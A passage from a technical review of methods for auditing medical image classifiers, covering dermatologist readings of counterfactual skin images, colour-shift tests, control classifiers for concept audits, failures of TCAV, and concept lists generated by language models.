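| DeepDerm | pinkness, small blood vessels, brown spots, redness | darker skin, hair, brown spots, redness |
| ModelDerm | skin grooves, hair, pinkness | redness, pinkness, darker skin |
| Scanoma | skin grooves, pinkness, net-like pattern, small blood vessels, brown spots | redness, brown spots, darker skin, small blood vessels |
| SSCD | blurriness, pinkness, brown spots | darker skin, redness, brown spots, hair, pinkness |
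| SIIM-ISIC | pinkness, redness, hair, darker skin | darker skin, darker image, redness, cooler colours, small blood vessels |

The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in up to 42% of dermoscopic pairs, with the highest rate for SIIM-ISIC. Hair was usually associated with "benign" in dermoscopic images but sometimes with "malignant" in photographs. More textured skin was associated with "benign" for Scanoma and ModelDerm, while brown spots were associated with either label, depending on the classifier. In the photographs, darker skin around the lesion was the second most common difference overall and was consistently associated with "malignant".

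Some of these directions are uncertain. The researchers assigned an attribute to "malignant" if the dermatologists noted it more than twice as often in the malignant version as in the benign one, and to "benign" if the reverse was true. Suppose the dermatologists noted an attribute 20 times for one classifier, which is 10% of the 200 readings of its dermoscopic pairs. If each note were equally likely to go either way, a split of more than two to one would occur about 12% of the time. Across five classifiers and dozens of attributes, chance would produce quite a few such splits.

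### Is a brown spot a fault?

Nobody had specified in advance how a correct classifier should treat these attributes, so the researchers compared their most common findings with the medical literature and the opinions of two dermatologists. They found little support for using the background, and they consider the influence of lighting and colour balance almost certainly undesirable.

Other attributes are harder to judge. Brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, and sun exposure is a risk factor for melanoma. DeGrave cites a study in which melanomas had sun-damaged skin around them more often than harmless moles did. A classifier that uses brown spots might be using real evidence, even though no established diagnostic guideline for melanoma includes them. Hair and skin grooves may indicate where on the body a lesion is. The dermatologists could name these changes, but deciding whether a good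 classifier should respond to them requires data on patients.

Agreement with dermatologists is not a reliable guide to a classifier's accuracy either. The dermatologists agreed with most of the classifiers about which version of an image looked more like a melanoma. They agreed most with Scanoma, although other classifiers were more accurate. Their agreement with ModelDerm on dermoscopic images was worse than chance.

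### Recolouring 20,260 images

A better test of a named difference is to make that change alone and see whether the output moves. For most attributes, DeGrave and colleagues had no reliable way to do this, because adding a pigment network, for example, tends to change other things too. Colour is easier. They used CIELUV, a colour system that describes each pixel by its lightness and two colour coordinates, $u^*$ and $v^*$. They left the lightness alone and shifted the coordinates of every pixel by the same amount:

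$$(u^*, v^*) \rightarrow (u^* + 20\cos\theta,\; v^* + 20\sin\theta)$$

The angle $\theta$ sets the tint, and the researchers chose the distance of 20 so that the change would be visible but plausible. They applied a range of tints to all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded the average change in each classifier's output.

The outputs moved in the directions expected from the dermatologists' notes. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's. The largest average change from any tint was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to change the classification of many borderline lesions. Two other ways of shifting the colours gave similar results.

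This is the strongest evidence in the audit, because it uses real images and does not depend on the generator or on what anyone noticed. It also supports the researchers' view that "pinker background" mostly means a tint over the whole picture, which lighting or camera settings can cause. It doesn't show what happens when only the skin is pinker, because the recolouring also tints the lesion. The researchers did not run a similar test for hair, brown spots or skin texture.

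The role of brightness was less clear. Darker skin in the altered photographs could represent a darker skin tone or just poorer lighting. To find out which, the researchers changed the brightness of real photographs in three ways, but the conclusions varied considerably with the method. The 2023 paper raises the possibility that darker skin directly leads to more "malignant" predictions, which the thesis states more cautiously.

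Such an effect, if it exists, would matter for patients but would not by itself explain DeepDerm's near-chance AUC on dark skin in the SkinCon study. Raising every score in that group by the same amount would cause more false alarms, but it would not change the ranking of the lesions or, therefore, the AUC.

### DeepDerm audited twice

DeepDerm allows a rough comparison between a list fixed in advance and names given afterwards.

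| | SkinCon audit | Counterfactual audit |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 656 photographs with many diagnoses | 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs of melanomas and look-alikes |
| Vocabulary | 22 medical terms fixed in advance | terms written after seeing the differences |
| What the researchers changed | the network's activations or last layer | the image |
| Main signs of malignancy | ulcer, small blood vessels, black | darker pigment, more colours, atypical pigment network |
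| Colour balance | no term for it | pinker images lower the melanoma score |

The two audits agree in part. "Black" in the SkinCon audit resembles "darker pigment" in the counterfactual audit, where erosion or ulceration was also among the ten most common differences for DeepDerm's photographs. Small blood vessels appear in both audits, but those in DeepDerm's counterfactual top ten were on the skin around the lesion. A SkinCon label applies to the whole photograph, so it can't show whether the vessels are on the lesion or around it.

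Pinkness is the clearest example of a concept found by leaving the list open. It was the third most common difference that dermatologists named in DeepDerm's dermoscopic images, and the recolouring confirmed that a tint affects the output.

Still, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because the images and methods also differed. The SkinCon audit used no dermoscopic images. SkinCon's weights describe a replacement layer, while the counterfactual images show what a generator changed to move the original network's score. A fair test would give the same altered pairs to two groups of dermatologists and restrict one group to SkinCon's 48 terms. Any difference in what they found would come mainly from that restriction.

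### What the dermatologists could not see

Dermatologists can name only the changes they notice. DeGrave points out that networks can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult, so a skin classifier might also use patterns that no dermatologist would recognise. The generator makes this problem worse because its training rewards any change that shifts the classifier's score, even one too faint to see. A visible change might therefore accompany an invisible one that causes most of the shift. The recolouring rules out an invisible change as the full explanation for the effect of pinkness, but not for the effects of attributes that nobody tested separately.

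The generator itself limits what the audit can find. Its design resembles that of CycleGAN, an image-translation network that handles large changes of shape poorly, so it may rarely alter the size of a lesion. "Size of lesion" appears in both lists of attributes but in none of the top tens, and its absence there is only weak evidence that the classifiers ignore size. The audit is also unlikely to detect the influence of features that are rare in the images, such as surgical stitches. And because the dermatologists recorded each difference separately, the audit can't show whether, say, redness matters only when the lesion is dark.

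The frequency of a difference also does not measure the size of its effect. For example, the dermatologists noted pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, but recolouring changed DeepDerm's output the most. The frequency depends on how easily the generator can make a change, how many images the change suits and how easily a person notices it. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. DeGrave therefore advises against fine comparisons of the frequencies.

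Despite these limits, the images were far more informative than heatmaps. The researchers first tried three common methods of highlighting important pixels, and learned only that a classifier might be relying on the lesion. In *More than skin deep*, an Allen School article about the audit, co-author Su-In Lee explains that skin attributes often overlap and differ in texture and tone. A heatmap can show which area mattered, but not whether its colour or its texture made the difference.

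### Pathologists and the colour of a stain

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to microscope images of tumours. The researchers replaced the older type of generator with a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. Unlike the dermatology team, they trained the classifiers themselves, using features from the generator's encoder, so the study does not audit existing products.

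Their use of experts was mostly less open-ended. For three tasks, pathologists ticked features on a checklist the researchers had prepared. In one, the generator turned images of bowel cancer into healthy tissue, and the raters saw abnormal cell nuclei disappear and goblet-like cells, which resemble the mucus-producing cells of a healthy bowel, appear. A pathologist would expect these changes, but a checklist of expected features leaves little room for unexpected findings. The raters also knew which image was the original. For breast and liver cancer, two raters instead summarised the changes in their own words, using 16 examples for each classifier.

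The study goes further than the dermatology audit in measuring the effect of colour. Laboratories stain tissue before examining it, and the stain varies, much as lighting does in skin photographs. For each pair, the researchers made two hybrid images, one with only the stain changed and one with only the tissue structure changed. Let $s_0$ be the classifier's raw score for the original, $s_1$ its score for the fully altered image, and $s_{\text{stain}}$ and $s_{\text{tissue}}$ its scores for the hybrids. The stain's share of the change is

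$$\phi_{\text{stain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{\text{stain}} - s_0) + (s_1 - s_{\text{tissue}})\right]$$

This averages the effect of changing the stain before the tissue and after it. Suppose the original image scores −1, the stain hybrid −0.5, the tissue hybrid 1.1 and the fully altered image 2. Changing the stain raises the score by 0.5 if done first and by 0.9 if done second, so the stain's share is the average, 0.7. The tissue accounts for the other 2.3 of the total change of 3.

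For a classifier that predicts microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers, most of the change came from the tissue. Žigutytė and colleagues caution that the shares are approximate because software cannot separate stain from structure perfectly. The shares still measure effect size, unlike counts of what experts noticed. A similar calculation for skin images could use the recolouring method to separate a tint from the other changes in each pair.

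Other developers of counterfactual images have not yet involved experts in this way. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) offers its images to clinicians who need to understand how a model fails. Whether clinicians find them useful for an audit is left to future work.

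## The seven-point checklist: testing an audit against classifiers with known targets

DeGrave and colleagues did not know in advance which concepts the classifiers they audited had learned, and of the differences the dermatologists named, they could confirm only the effect of colour. One way to know what an audit should find is to train a classifier on a known concept. For example, an audit of a network that has learned to recognise only irregular blotches of pigment should report blotches. Such a network is a positive control. A negative control is a network that has learned nothing about the task, so an audit should find little in it.

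Rahman and colleagues used both kinds of control to test an audit of melanoma classifiers. Their vocabulary was the seven signs on the melanoma checklist. They wrote each pass rule into their code before the run that tested it.

### From a dermatologist's label to a knob

The expert labels come from Derm7pt, which has only 1,011 cases. ISIC 2020 has 33,126 images, but nobody has labelled them for the seven signs. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained a concept bottleneck model on Derm7pt (model A) and used its scores as pseudo-labels for the ISIC images. They then trained a diffusion model to generate skin images from seven such scores.

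To audit a classifier, the researchers raise one score from 0 to 1, keep the other six scores and the random starting noise the same, and record the change in the classifier's melanoma logit. They repeat this from four starting points, two based on the scores of real images and two on artificial extremes. Because model A had supplied the generator's labels, they trained a second network, model B, on Derm7pt to measure the effect of changing each score.

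A concept can change its meaning at each step, as the blue-whitish veil shows. *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2026) reports that 195 Derm7pt images have the veil label and that 62% of these are melanomas. So about 121 of the dataset's 252 melanomas, or 48%, have the label. In ISIC 2020, model A gave a veil score of at least 0.5 to 13 of 584 melanomas, or 2%. Some of the gap may be real, because Derm7pt's images also served as teaching material and may include more striking cases. But a gap this large suggests that model A misses many veils in images from a new source.

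Rahman and colleagues ran model B on PH2, a set of 200 images, to check expert labels from another centre. Its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.92 for streaks, veil and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded). Its AUC for telling an atypical pigment network from a typical one was 0.58, not far above chance.

Results within Derm7pt look much better. Model B's average AUC there was 0.849, and *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports 0.910 for its own model. But the contrast with 0.58 exaggerates the loss between centres. Typical and atypical networks both counted as "present" in the 0.849 result, so it doesn't test whether model B can tell them apart. The researchers had also shrunk every image to 128 × 128 pixels, which may have blurred the fine lines of the network, and experts agree only moderately on this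 sign.

The two centres also recorded different features. PH2 has no labels for blood vessels or blotches of pigment, and *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020), an earlier study that took concepts from both datasets, notes that PH2 doesn't separate regular from irregular streaks.

A further problem is that only four of the seven knobs raised model B's score for their own sign more than any other knob did: those for pigment network, vessels, pigmentation and regression structures. The knobs for veil, streaks and dots failed this test. The test is lenient because it ignores what else a knob changes. The pigmentation knob passed even though it raised the veil score by 7.2 standard deviations and the pigmentation score by only 3.2. The standard deviations are those of scores on real images, so if veil scores hardly vary there, 7.2 may be a fairly small change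 on the original scale. Even so, a classifier that used only veil would probably react more to the pigmentation knob than to the veil knob.

### A positive control that learned the wrong concept

For their first positive controls, Rahman and colleagues trained one network to separate the top quarter of ISIC images from the bottom quarter by pigmentation score, and another to do the same by veil score. To pass, the target's knob had to have the largest positive and significant effect in the audit from at least three of the four starting points. The pigmentation control passed from all four, but the veil control passed from none, so the audit was not valid by the researchers' own rule.

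They traced the failure to the control. Nearly all the veil scores were close to zero (the median was 0.0004), so ranking images by them hardly separated images with a veil from images without one. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil score, but by 1.22 in vessels and by 1.12, in the opposite direction, in pigment network. A network could learn these labels most easily by detecting vessels. The audit's results fit this explanation, since the vessel and pigmentation knobs each moved the control's logit by 4.9, while the veil knob moved it by 1.2.

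So the audit may well have described this network correctly, and the name "veil control" was wrong. But the veil knob was also poor, and a properly trained veil control might have failed too. The researchers built no further controls for veil, streaks or dots, so the audit remains unvalidated for those three of the seven signs.

For the other four signs, they built better controls by pairing each image that scored high on the target with a low-scoring image that had the same diagnosis and similar scores on the other six signs. The paired groups differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target and by at most 0.158 in anything else. They built four controls for each sign, three with the ResNet-50 design and one vision transformer, and all 16 passed.

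This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the four controls for each sign share the same image pairs and differ only in network design or random seed. Rahman and colleagues therefore count concepts instead of controls, which gives four successes. The labels were also circular, because model A's scores defined both the knobs and the controls. If model A scored hair as pigment network, the knob would draw hair, the control would detect hair, and the audit would pass.

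The researchers therefore built a second set of matched controls using model B's scores. All 12 passed, covering pigment network, vessels and pigmentation. The researchers could not test regression structures, which had only 37 of the required 50 training pairs. The second set makes the result more convincing but doesn't fully remove the circularity, since model B learned from the same Derm7pt images and could share model A's mistakes. The matching also depends on which model does the scoring. Pairs that were balanced on one model's scores differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations in another sign when the second model scored them.

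### How TCAV did on the same classifiers

Rahman and colleagues ran three other methods on these controls. The first was their own version of TCAV, which had to rank the target highest, with a score significantly different from random, in at least six of eight settings. The second was the version of TCAV in Captum, a widely used software library. The third was a linear fit of each classifier's logit to model B's concept scores and the average colour of real images.

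| Method | Faulty veil control | Matched controls, model A labels | Matched controls, model B labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobs | failed | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, own version | passed | 11 of 16 | not tested |
| TCAV, Captum | failed | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Linear fit | no rule set | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 (circular) |

TCAV passed the veil control, but the test was circular. TCAV's example images of "veil" came from those with the highest veil scores, and the same scores had supplied the control's labels. Both sets of images showed more vessels and less pigment network. The vector named "veil" therefore matched what the control had learned, although neither had much to do with veils.

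Four of TCAV's five failures on the matched controls involved the vision transformers. On ResNet-50 it recovered 11 of 12 targets, far better than guessing among seven signs. Its result on the negative control is more worrying, because the largest TCAV effect for a network trained on shuffled melanoma labels was 83% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers, above the 25% limit.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. In the last layers of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, only averaging and one linear layer remain before the output. The logit is $w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is the averaged activations, so its gradient is $w$ for every image. For a concept vector $v$, TCAV then computes

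$$S(x) = w \cdot v$$

The value of $w \cdot v$ has the same sign for all images, so each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, however small the effect. With Captum, 95.8% of the scores were 0 or 1. The smooth function that Schnoor and colleagues propose should at least distinguish a tiny value of $w \cdot v$ from a large one.

The vector itself can also point the wrong way. Suppose a layer has two activations and the logit is $a_1 - a_2$. A concept adds 1 to both, so it leaves the logit unchanged. For other reasons, $a_1$ has a variance of 4 and $a_2$ a variance of 1. The best linear classifier for detecting the concept trusts the steadier activation more and weights each by its shift divided by its variance, which gives the vector (0.25, 1). Then

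$$S(x) = 0.25 - 1 = -0.75$$

TCAV would give a score of 0, meaning that the concept counts against the class, although the network ignores it.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose computing the concept vector as the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, this gives (1, 1), so $S(x)$ is correctly 0. They tested the idea by adding timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin dataset and finding the true direction by comparing the same image with and without a timestamp. Their vectors were closer than ordinary CAVs to that direction in every layer of the network, although ordinary CAVs were better at separating the two groups of images.

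They also tested TCAV on drawings of birds in which a single part, such as the wing, defined each class. Their vectors got the best possible result on two networks, while on ResNet18 every kind of vector did. The ResNet18 result may mean little. The measure was the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5, so a score of 0, which has the wrong sign, counts as much as a score of 1. If only averaging and a linear layer followed the layer they examined, any vector would have scored 0 or 1.

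Subtracting averages would not have fixed the veil test either, because images with high veil scores also had more vessels, and subtraction keeps that difference.

### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

The knob audit failed its negative control once each effect was divided by the spread of the classifier's own logits on real images. Before this scaling, the largest effect on the network trained on shuffled labels was 0.091 logits, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. That ratio of 0.023 was well below the limit of 0.25. But the shuffled-label network's outputs hardly varied, so scaling raised the ratio to 0.47.

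They then trained 17 more networks on shuffled labels and audited all 18 with the knobs. The significance test flagged a positive effect in 13% of the combinations of network, knob and starting point. The test treats each generated series of images as an independent case, so it can show that one network reacts to a knob, but not that melanoma training caused the reaction. The pass rule for positive controls would have accepted four of the 18 as pigmentation controls and one as a pigment-network control. These networks had started from weights trained on everyday photographs, and a visible change in an image can alter such a network's output even if it has learned nothing useful about skin.

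A stricter measure takes the target's effect, subtracts the largest effect of any other knob, and divides by the spread of the logits. On this measure, all eight pigment-network controls, all eight vessel controls, and seven of the eight pigmentation controls scored above every shuffled network. The regression controls scored close to zero, so they had passed only very narrowly before. Rahman and colleagues chose this measure after seeing the results, and it still needs a test on new controls.

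### What the melanoma classifiers responded to

The first audit covered six melanoma classifiers trained on ISIC 2020. For each of the four usable knobs, the table shows the classifiers' average response alongside the checks.

| Sign | Model B on PH2 labels (AUC) | Matched controls passed | Mean change in melanoma logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | no labels | 8 of 8 | +2.77 |
| Regression structures | 0.84–0.92 | 4 of 4, by tiny margins | +2.17 |
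| Vessels | no labels | 8 of 8 | +0.29 |
| Pigment network | 0.58 (atypical against typical) | 8 of 8 | +0.05 |

With nine retrained classifiers added, the pigmentation knob raised the melanoma logit in all 15, by 3.12 on average. A rise of that size would move a melanoma score of 0.05 to about 0.54. The knob also raised the logit in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, a different collection, by 4.01 on average. The effect of regression structures carried over less well, with a clear rise in only one of those six.

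The contrast with networks trained on shuffled labels is less striking. Relative to the spread of their logits, the first six melanoma classifiers had a mean pigmentation response of 1.01, about four times the shuffled networks' mean of 0.23. But the 95th percentile of the shuffled networks was 0.88, so at least one of them responded almost as strongly as a typical melanoma classifier. That percentile is imprecise because there were only 18 shuffled networks.

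The meaning of "pigmentation" is also unclear here, because turning the knob changes veil, streaks and colour as well as blotches. Rahman and colleagues used a linear model to divide up the effect, attributing 0.38 to 1.38 logits to pigmentation, 0.38 to 1.40 to colour and at most 0.50 to veil. In the 31 series where pigmentation changed more than any other sign, the logit still rose in all six classifiers. Veil is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but darkening or a change of tint may matter as much as blotches.

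The near-zero result for pigment network needs even more caution. It is weak evidence that the classifiers have their priorities wrong, even though the 1998 checklist ranks an atypical network above irregular pigmentation. No dermatologist checked whether the knob produces a network that looks atypical, and the AUC of 0.58 gives little reason to assume that it does. Rahman and colleagues call the contrast a question for clinical validation and do not claim to have found a defect.

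The methods gave different results for vessels. The linear fit to real images gave vessels the largest weight in all six classifiers, but the vessel knob had almost no effect. The knob also lowers other signs, and the researchers estimate that this hid part of the response. The linear fit had recovered the target of every matched control, but matching removes most of the overlap between concepts, and that overlap caused the linear fit's error in the truck example. The melanoma classifiers learned from images in which the signs do occur together.

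### Planted signals and missing concepts

Earlier tests avoided doubtful labels by planting an artificial signal, so the experimenter knew exactly which images contained it. Kim and colleagues, for example, wrote captions into photographs. But a caption or a hospital tag is much easier to define than an atypical pigment network, so success with one is little evidence of success with the other.

However, planted signals can test what happens when the list lacks the concept a classifier uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. In one version, they put a hospital tag on every X-ray from the youngest group. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding the tag to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that group.

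TCAV detected the network's reliance on the tag when "tag" was on the list. It also detected a pattern of stripes, but it detected a blurred background poorly, even when that concept was on the list. When the list held only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores for the network that relied on the tag did not differ significantly from those for a sound network. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but an auditor would have had no reason to be suspicious.

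A study with 200 participants gave a similar result. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With TCAV, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 2 among people who had been told about possible planted signals and 3 among those who had not. Among people who saw only the classifier's predictions, the median was 4 in both groups.

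*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals after all. Its test also compares explanations of networks with and without the signal, but someone auditing a finished product rarely has a version without it.

TCAV can also produce false positives. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), a network classified coloured bars by orientation, which was unrelated to colour. TCAV still marked colour as significant in two of three layers. Goyal and colleagues had found a similar error when colour and orientation were correlated, but correlation can't explain the error here.

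All 28 of Rahman and colleagues' matched controls had a target that was on the checklist and had its own knob. Their passes support the audit's ability to detect pigment network, vessels and pigmentation, at least as the two Derm7pt models score them. They don't test coverage, because no control relied on anything outside the checklist. Colour is not on the checklist, yet changing only the colour of the generated images moved the melanoma logit by 0.84 to 2.49 on average. Even with colour included, the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variance in the classifiers' responses.

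The labels in Derm7pt also suggest that the seven signs omit some diagnostic information. Nápoles and colleagues found 306 images, including 54% of the melanomas, with the same labels for all seven signs as an image with a conflicting diagnosis. A classifier that uses only these labels can be right on at most 92.1% of the dataset. Even this limit is generous, because an image with a unique combination of labels cannot conflict with another, and the 1,011 images have 305 different combinations.

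Some conflicts may be labelling errors. In one pair, a melanoma and a harmless growth are both labelled with hairpin-shaped vessels as their only sign. Nápoles and colleagues write that the melanoma seems to show irregular vessels and irregular pigmentation instead, and they ask for dermatologists to check. Other conflicts probably involve lesions that do match on all seven signs, and a classifier that tells those apart must be using other information.

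An auditor could test coverage by training a control classifier on a feature not on the list, such as a ruler beside the lesion, and checking whether the audit gives any warning. The knob audit probably would not, because a classifier that relied only on rulers would respond weakly to all seven knobs, like many of the networks trained on shuffled labels.

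## Concept lists proposed by language models

An auditor who wants to add "ruler" to the seven-point checklist normally needs images labelled for rulers, and this labelling work keeps most vocabularies short. Since 2023, many researchers have avoided it by having a language model write the list of concepts and an image-text model such as CLIP score the images. They can score thousands of concepts within a day without help from experts or annotators.

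### From a prompt to a score

The usual procedure comes from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-3, an early large language model, three prompts for each class, asking for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ran each prompt twice. For "scuba diver", the features GPT-3 listed were a wet suit, flippers, a diving tank and "a person wearing a scuba mask and breathing apparatus".

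Five filters then remove concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too close to a class name, too close to another concept, rare in the training images according to CLIP, or hard to reproduce from the network's activations. The entry about the mask has 53 characters, so the length filter deletes it, and the diver class is left without a concept for the mask unless GPT-3 also produces a shorter version.

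For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the filters cut one list from 177 concepts to 142. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), similar filters removed about a third of the concepts generated for each class. Some deletions are sensible, such as "4 wheels" when the list already has "four wheels". But the CIFAR-10 filters also removed "legs" because CLIP's scores for it were too low, although six of the ten classes are animals with legs. Removing concepts that CLIP measures badly is reasonable when the aim is to build a classifier from CLIP's scores, but an audit could then miss a concept that the network relies on.

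CLIP scores every training image for each remaining concept, and a new linear layer learns to reproduce those scores from the network's activations. For one concept, let $p$ be CLIP's scores for all the training images and $q$ the layer's scores, both standardised. Training maximises

$$\text{sim}(p, q) = \frac{p^3 \cdot q^3}{\lVert p^3 \rVert \, \lVert q^3 \rVert}$$

where each score is cubed separately. An image three standard deviations above the average enters as 27, and an image one standard deviation above it enters as 1. The layer therefore learns "flippers" mostly from the few images that CLIP scores highest. If those all show divers in blue water, the blue water may be enough. A final layer predicts the class from the concept scores, using only 25 to 35 of them per class.

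*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a similar method for chest X-rays, with concepts from the language model GPT-4o and scores from a version of CLIP trained on medical images. It sorts the scores into two clusters to get yes-or-no labels. Clustering produces two groups even when every X-ray shows the concept, so getting a "positive" and a "negative" group doesn't show that the concept varies.

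### Accuracy is a poor test of the list

On CUB's birds, the label-free model was right 74.3% of the time without using the field-guide attributes, while an earlier kind of concept bottleneck model that did use them reached 59.6%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this gap doesn't show that GPT-3 wrote the better list. More seriously, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that replaced the concepts with random words and got similar accuracy. This is possible because a model with hundreds of scores can use them to encode the class, whatever their names are.

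*Measuring What Matters* allows a cleaner comparison because its drawn robots have known features. The researchers trained models on five concept lists for the same two-class task. The table shows accuracy for a CBM, before and after setting every uncertain concept to its true value, and for a CEM, the variant that also uses hidden vectors.

| Concept list | CBM, uncorrected | CBM, corrected | CEM, uncorrected |
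|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% | 84.2% |
| Concepts annotators would list, true labels | 77.6% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 84.8% |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 85.3% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 83.8% |

The CEM's accuracy varies by only two points across the five lists, so it doesn't show which list is the true one. Corrections do distinguish the lists, because they raise the CBM's accuracy when its training labels were true and lower it when the lists or labels were machine-generated, in one case almost to chance.

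To find out why, the researchers rounded the models' own concept scores to yes or no. This changed none of the answers, yet accuracy on the automated lists fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on extra information in the exact scores, a problem known as leakage. The CBM columns don't isolate the effect of the list, because the three automated lists were tested with the label-free design and the other two with the standard one. But the researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets.

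They also tried a language model as the corrector. The model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the model recovered only 11% of the possible gain in accuracy, compared with 42% for the expert. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A labeller with a good average score can therefore still fail on the concept that matters most.

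Generated lists also vary between runs. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their concept list for ImageNet, the model's accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% before. However, the concepts used to explain predictions for the same photographs could be quite different. Two auditors using the same prompts could therefore file different reports about models with nearly the same accuracy.

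Human ratings are more direct evidence, and they were fairly high. For each of 4,505 concepts in the ImageNet model, three crowd workers saw the ten images that scored highest on the concept and rated how well its name fitted them. The average was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for automatically named neurons in an ordinary network. But workers who saw ten photographs of divers would rate "flippers" highly even if the score depended on the water. The test would be harder to pass if workers also saw divers without flippers.

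### Language-Anchored Decomposition

A label-free model has new final layers, so its explanations describe a replacement for the original classifier. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, July 2026) presents Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), a method that leaves the classifier unchanged.

For each class, the language model gpt-4o-mini generates 25 phrases of two or three words. One phrase for the retinal diseases is "drusen-like structures"; drusen are yellow deposits typical of age-related macular degeneration. To locate a concept, the researchers draw a small red circle at one point on the image and use BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, to score how well the marked image matches the phrase. Repeating this over a grid of points gives a map of scores for each concept.

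The maps form a table $S$, with a row for each location and a column for each concept. The network's activations at the same locations form a table $A$. LAD then looks for a table $W$, with no negative entries, such that

$$A \approx S W^\top$$

Each column of $W$ is the pattern of activations that LAD assigns to one concept. For a new image, LAD keeps $W$ fixed and works out the strength of each concept from the network's activations, without using BiomedCLIP again.

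Akash and colleagues say that this ties each pattern to its name, but the tie can be loose. Suppose two concepts have the same map $s$, and their patterns are $w_1$ and $w_2$. Together they contribute

$$s w_1^\top + s w_2^\top = s (w_1 + w_2)^\top$$

Only the sum affects the fit, so the data don't determine which part belongs to which name. Real maps are rarely identical, but 25 phrases about the same disease could easily have similar maps, especially if the scores respond mainly to the disease.

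The researchers tested the concepts by removing the most important ones from the activations and measuring how much the classifier's performance fell. A higher score means that the removed concepts mattered more. The other methods in the table find patterns without naming them.

| Method | Retinal photographs | Dermoscopic skin images |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.954 | 0.418 |
| FACE | 0.863 | 0.254 |
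| CRAFT | 0.850 | 0.366 |
| ICE | 0.455 | not reported |

The retinal result is strong evidence that LAD found directions the classifier needs. In one example, the concept "drusen-like structures" was also located on the yellow deposits, as an eye doctor would expect. But the deletion score does not test the names, because shuffling the 25 names among the 25 directions would not change it.

Akash and colleagues argue that the language matters because the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507 when they replaced the fixed maps with learned ones. This drop shows that fixed maps help to find influential directions. To show that the words were responsible, they would also have needed to test maps made from unrelated words, such as the names of kitchen utensils for retinal images. That control seems necessary given how well random words can work in a bottleneck model.

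### Concepts on the edge of the lesion

The skin classifier distinguished seven kinds of lesion with a balanced accuracy of 0.846, higher than the retinal classifier's 0.755. Its concept maps mostly covered the lesion's border and the surrounding skin. For ordinary moles, "irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" formed a ring around the edge and left out the pigmented centre. For melanoma, "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches" covered the margin and the neighbouring skin. Basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, was the main exception.

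Dermatologists give most weight to structures inside the lesion, such as the pigment network and colour variation. Akash and colleagues think this explains the low deletion score, because removing concepts at the border leaves the evidence inside the lesion intact. They advise against treating the maps as a complete account of clinical reasoning.

LAD's low score on the skin images may be partly due to the wording of its generated concepts. A correct map of "surrounding redness" has to fall outside the lesion, and a lesion's shape is visible at its edge. The checklist's "atypical pigment network" is at least a feature of the interior. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, since CRAFT and FACE use no words and scored even lower. Running LAD again with the seven checklist signs would show how much of the problem came from the generated list.

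LAD did even worse on a vision transformer trained on everyday photographs. The region for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the region for "cold blooded" covered the rock and water around a crocodile. Cold-bloodedness isn't visible in a photograph, but the phrase had passed filters meant to keep only visual concepts.

### Finding the directions first

In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) questioned whether anyone could know in advance which concepts a network encodes, so they first found directions that reconstruct the network's activations and interpreted them afterwards. For a typical ImageNet photograph, their model used 21 of its 3,000 directions, while a label-free model used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts. The directions have numbers instead of names, so a person had to work out what they meant. For example,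 direction 1985 was interpreted as "saw blade", and its match with a picture of a chainsaw dropped sharply when the researchers removed the blade.

De Santis and colleagues automated the naming in March 2026. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many units, only a few of which are active for any image. To check how much the units capture, they compute

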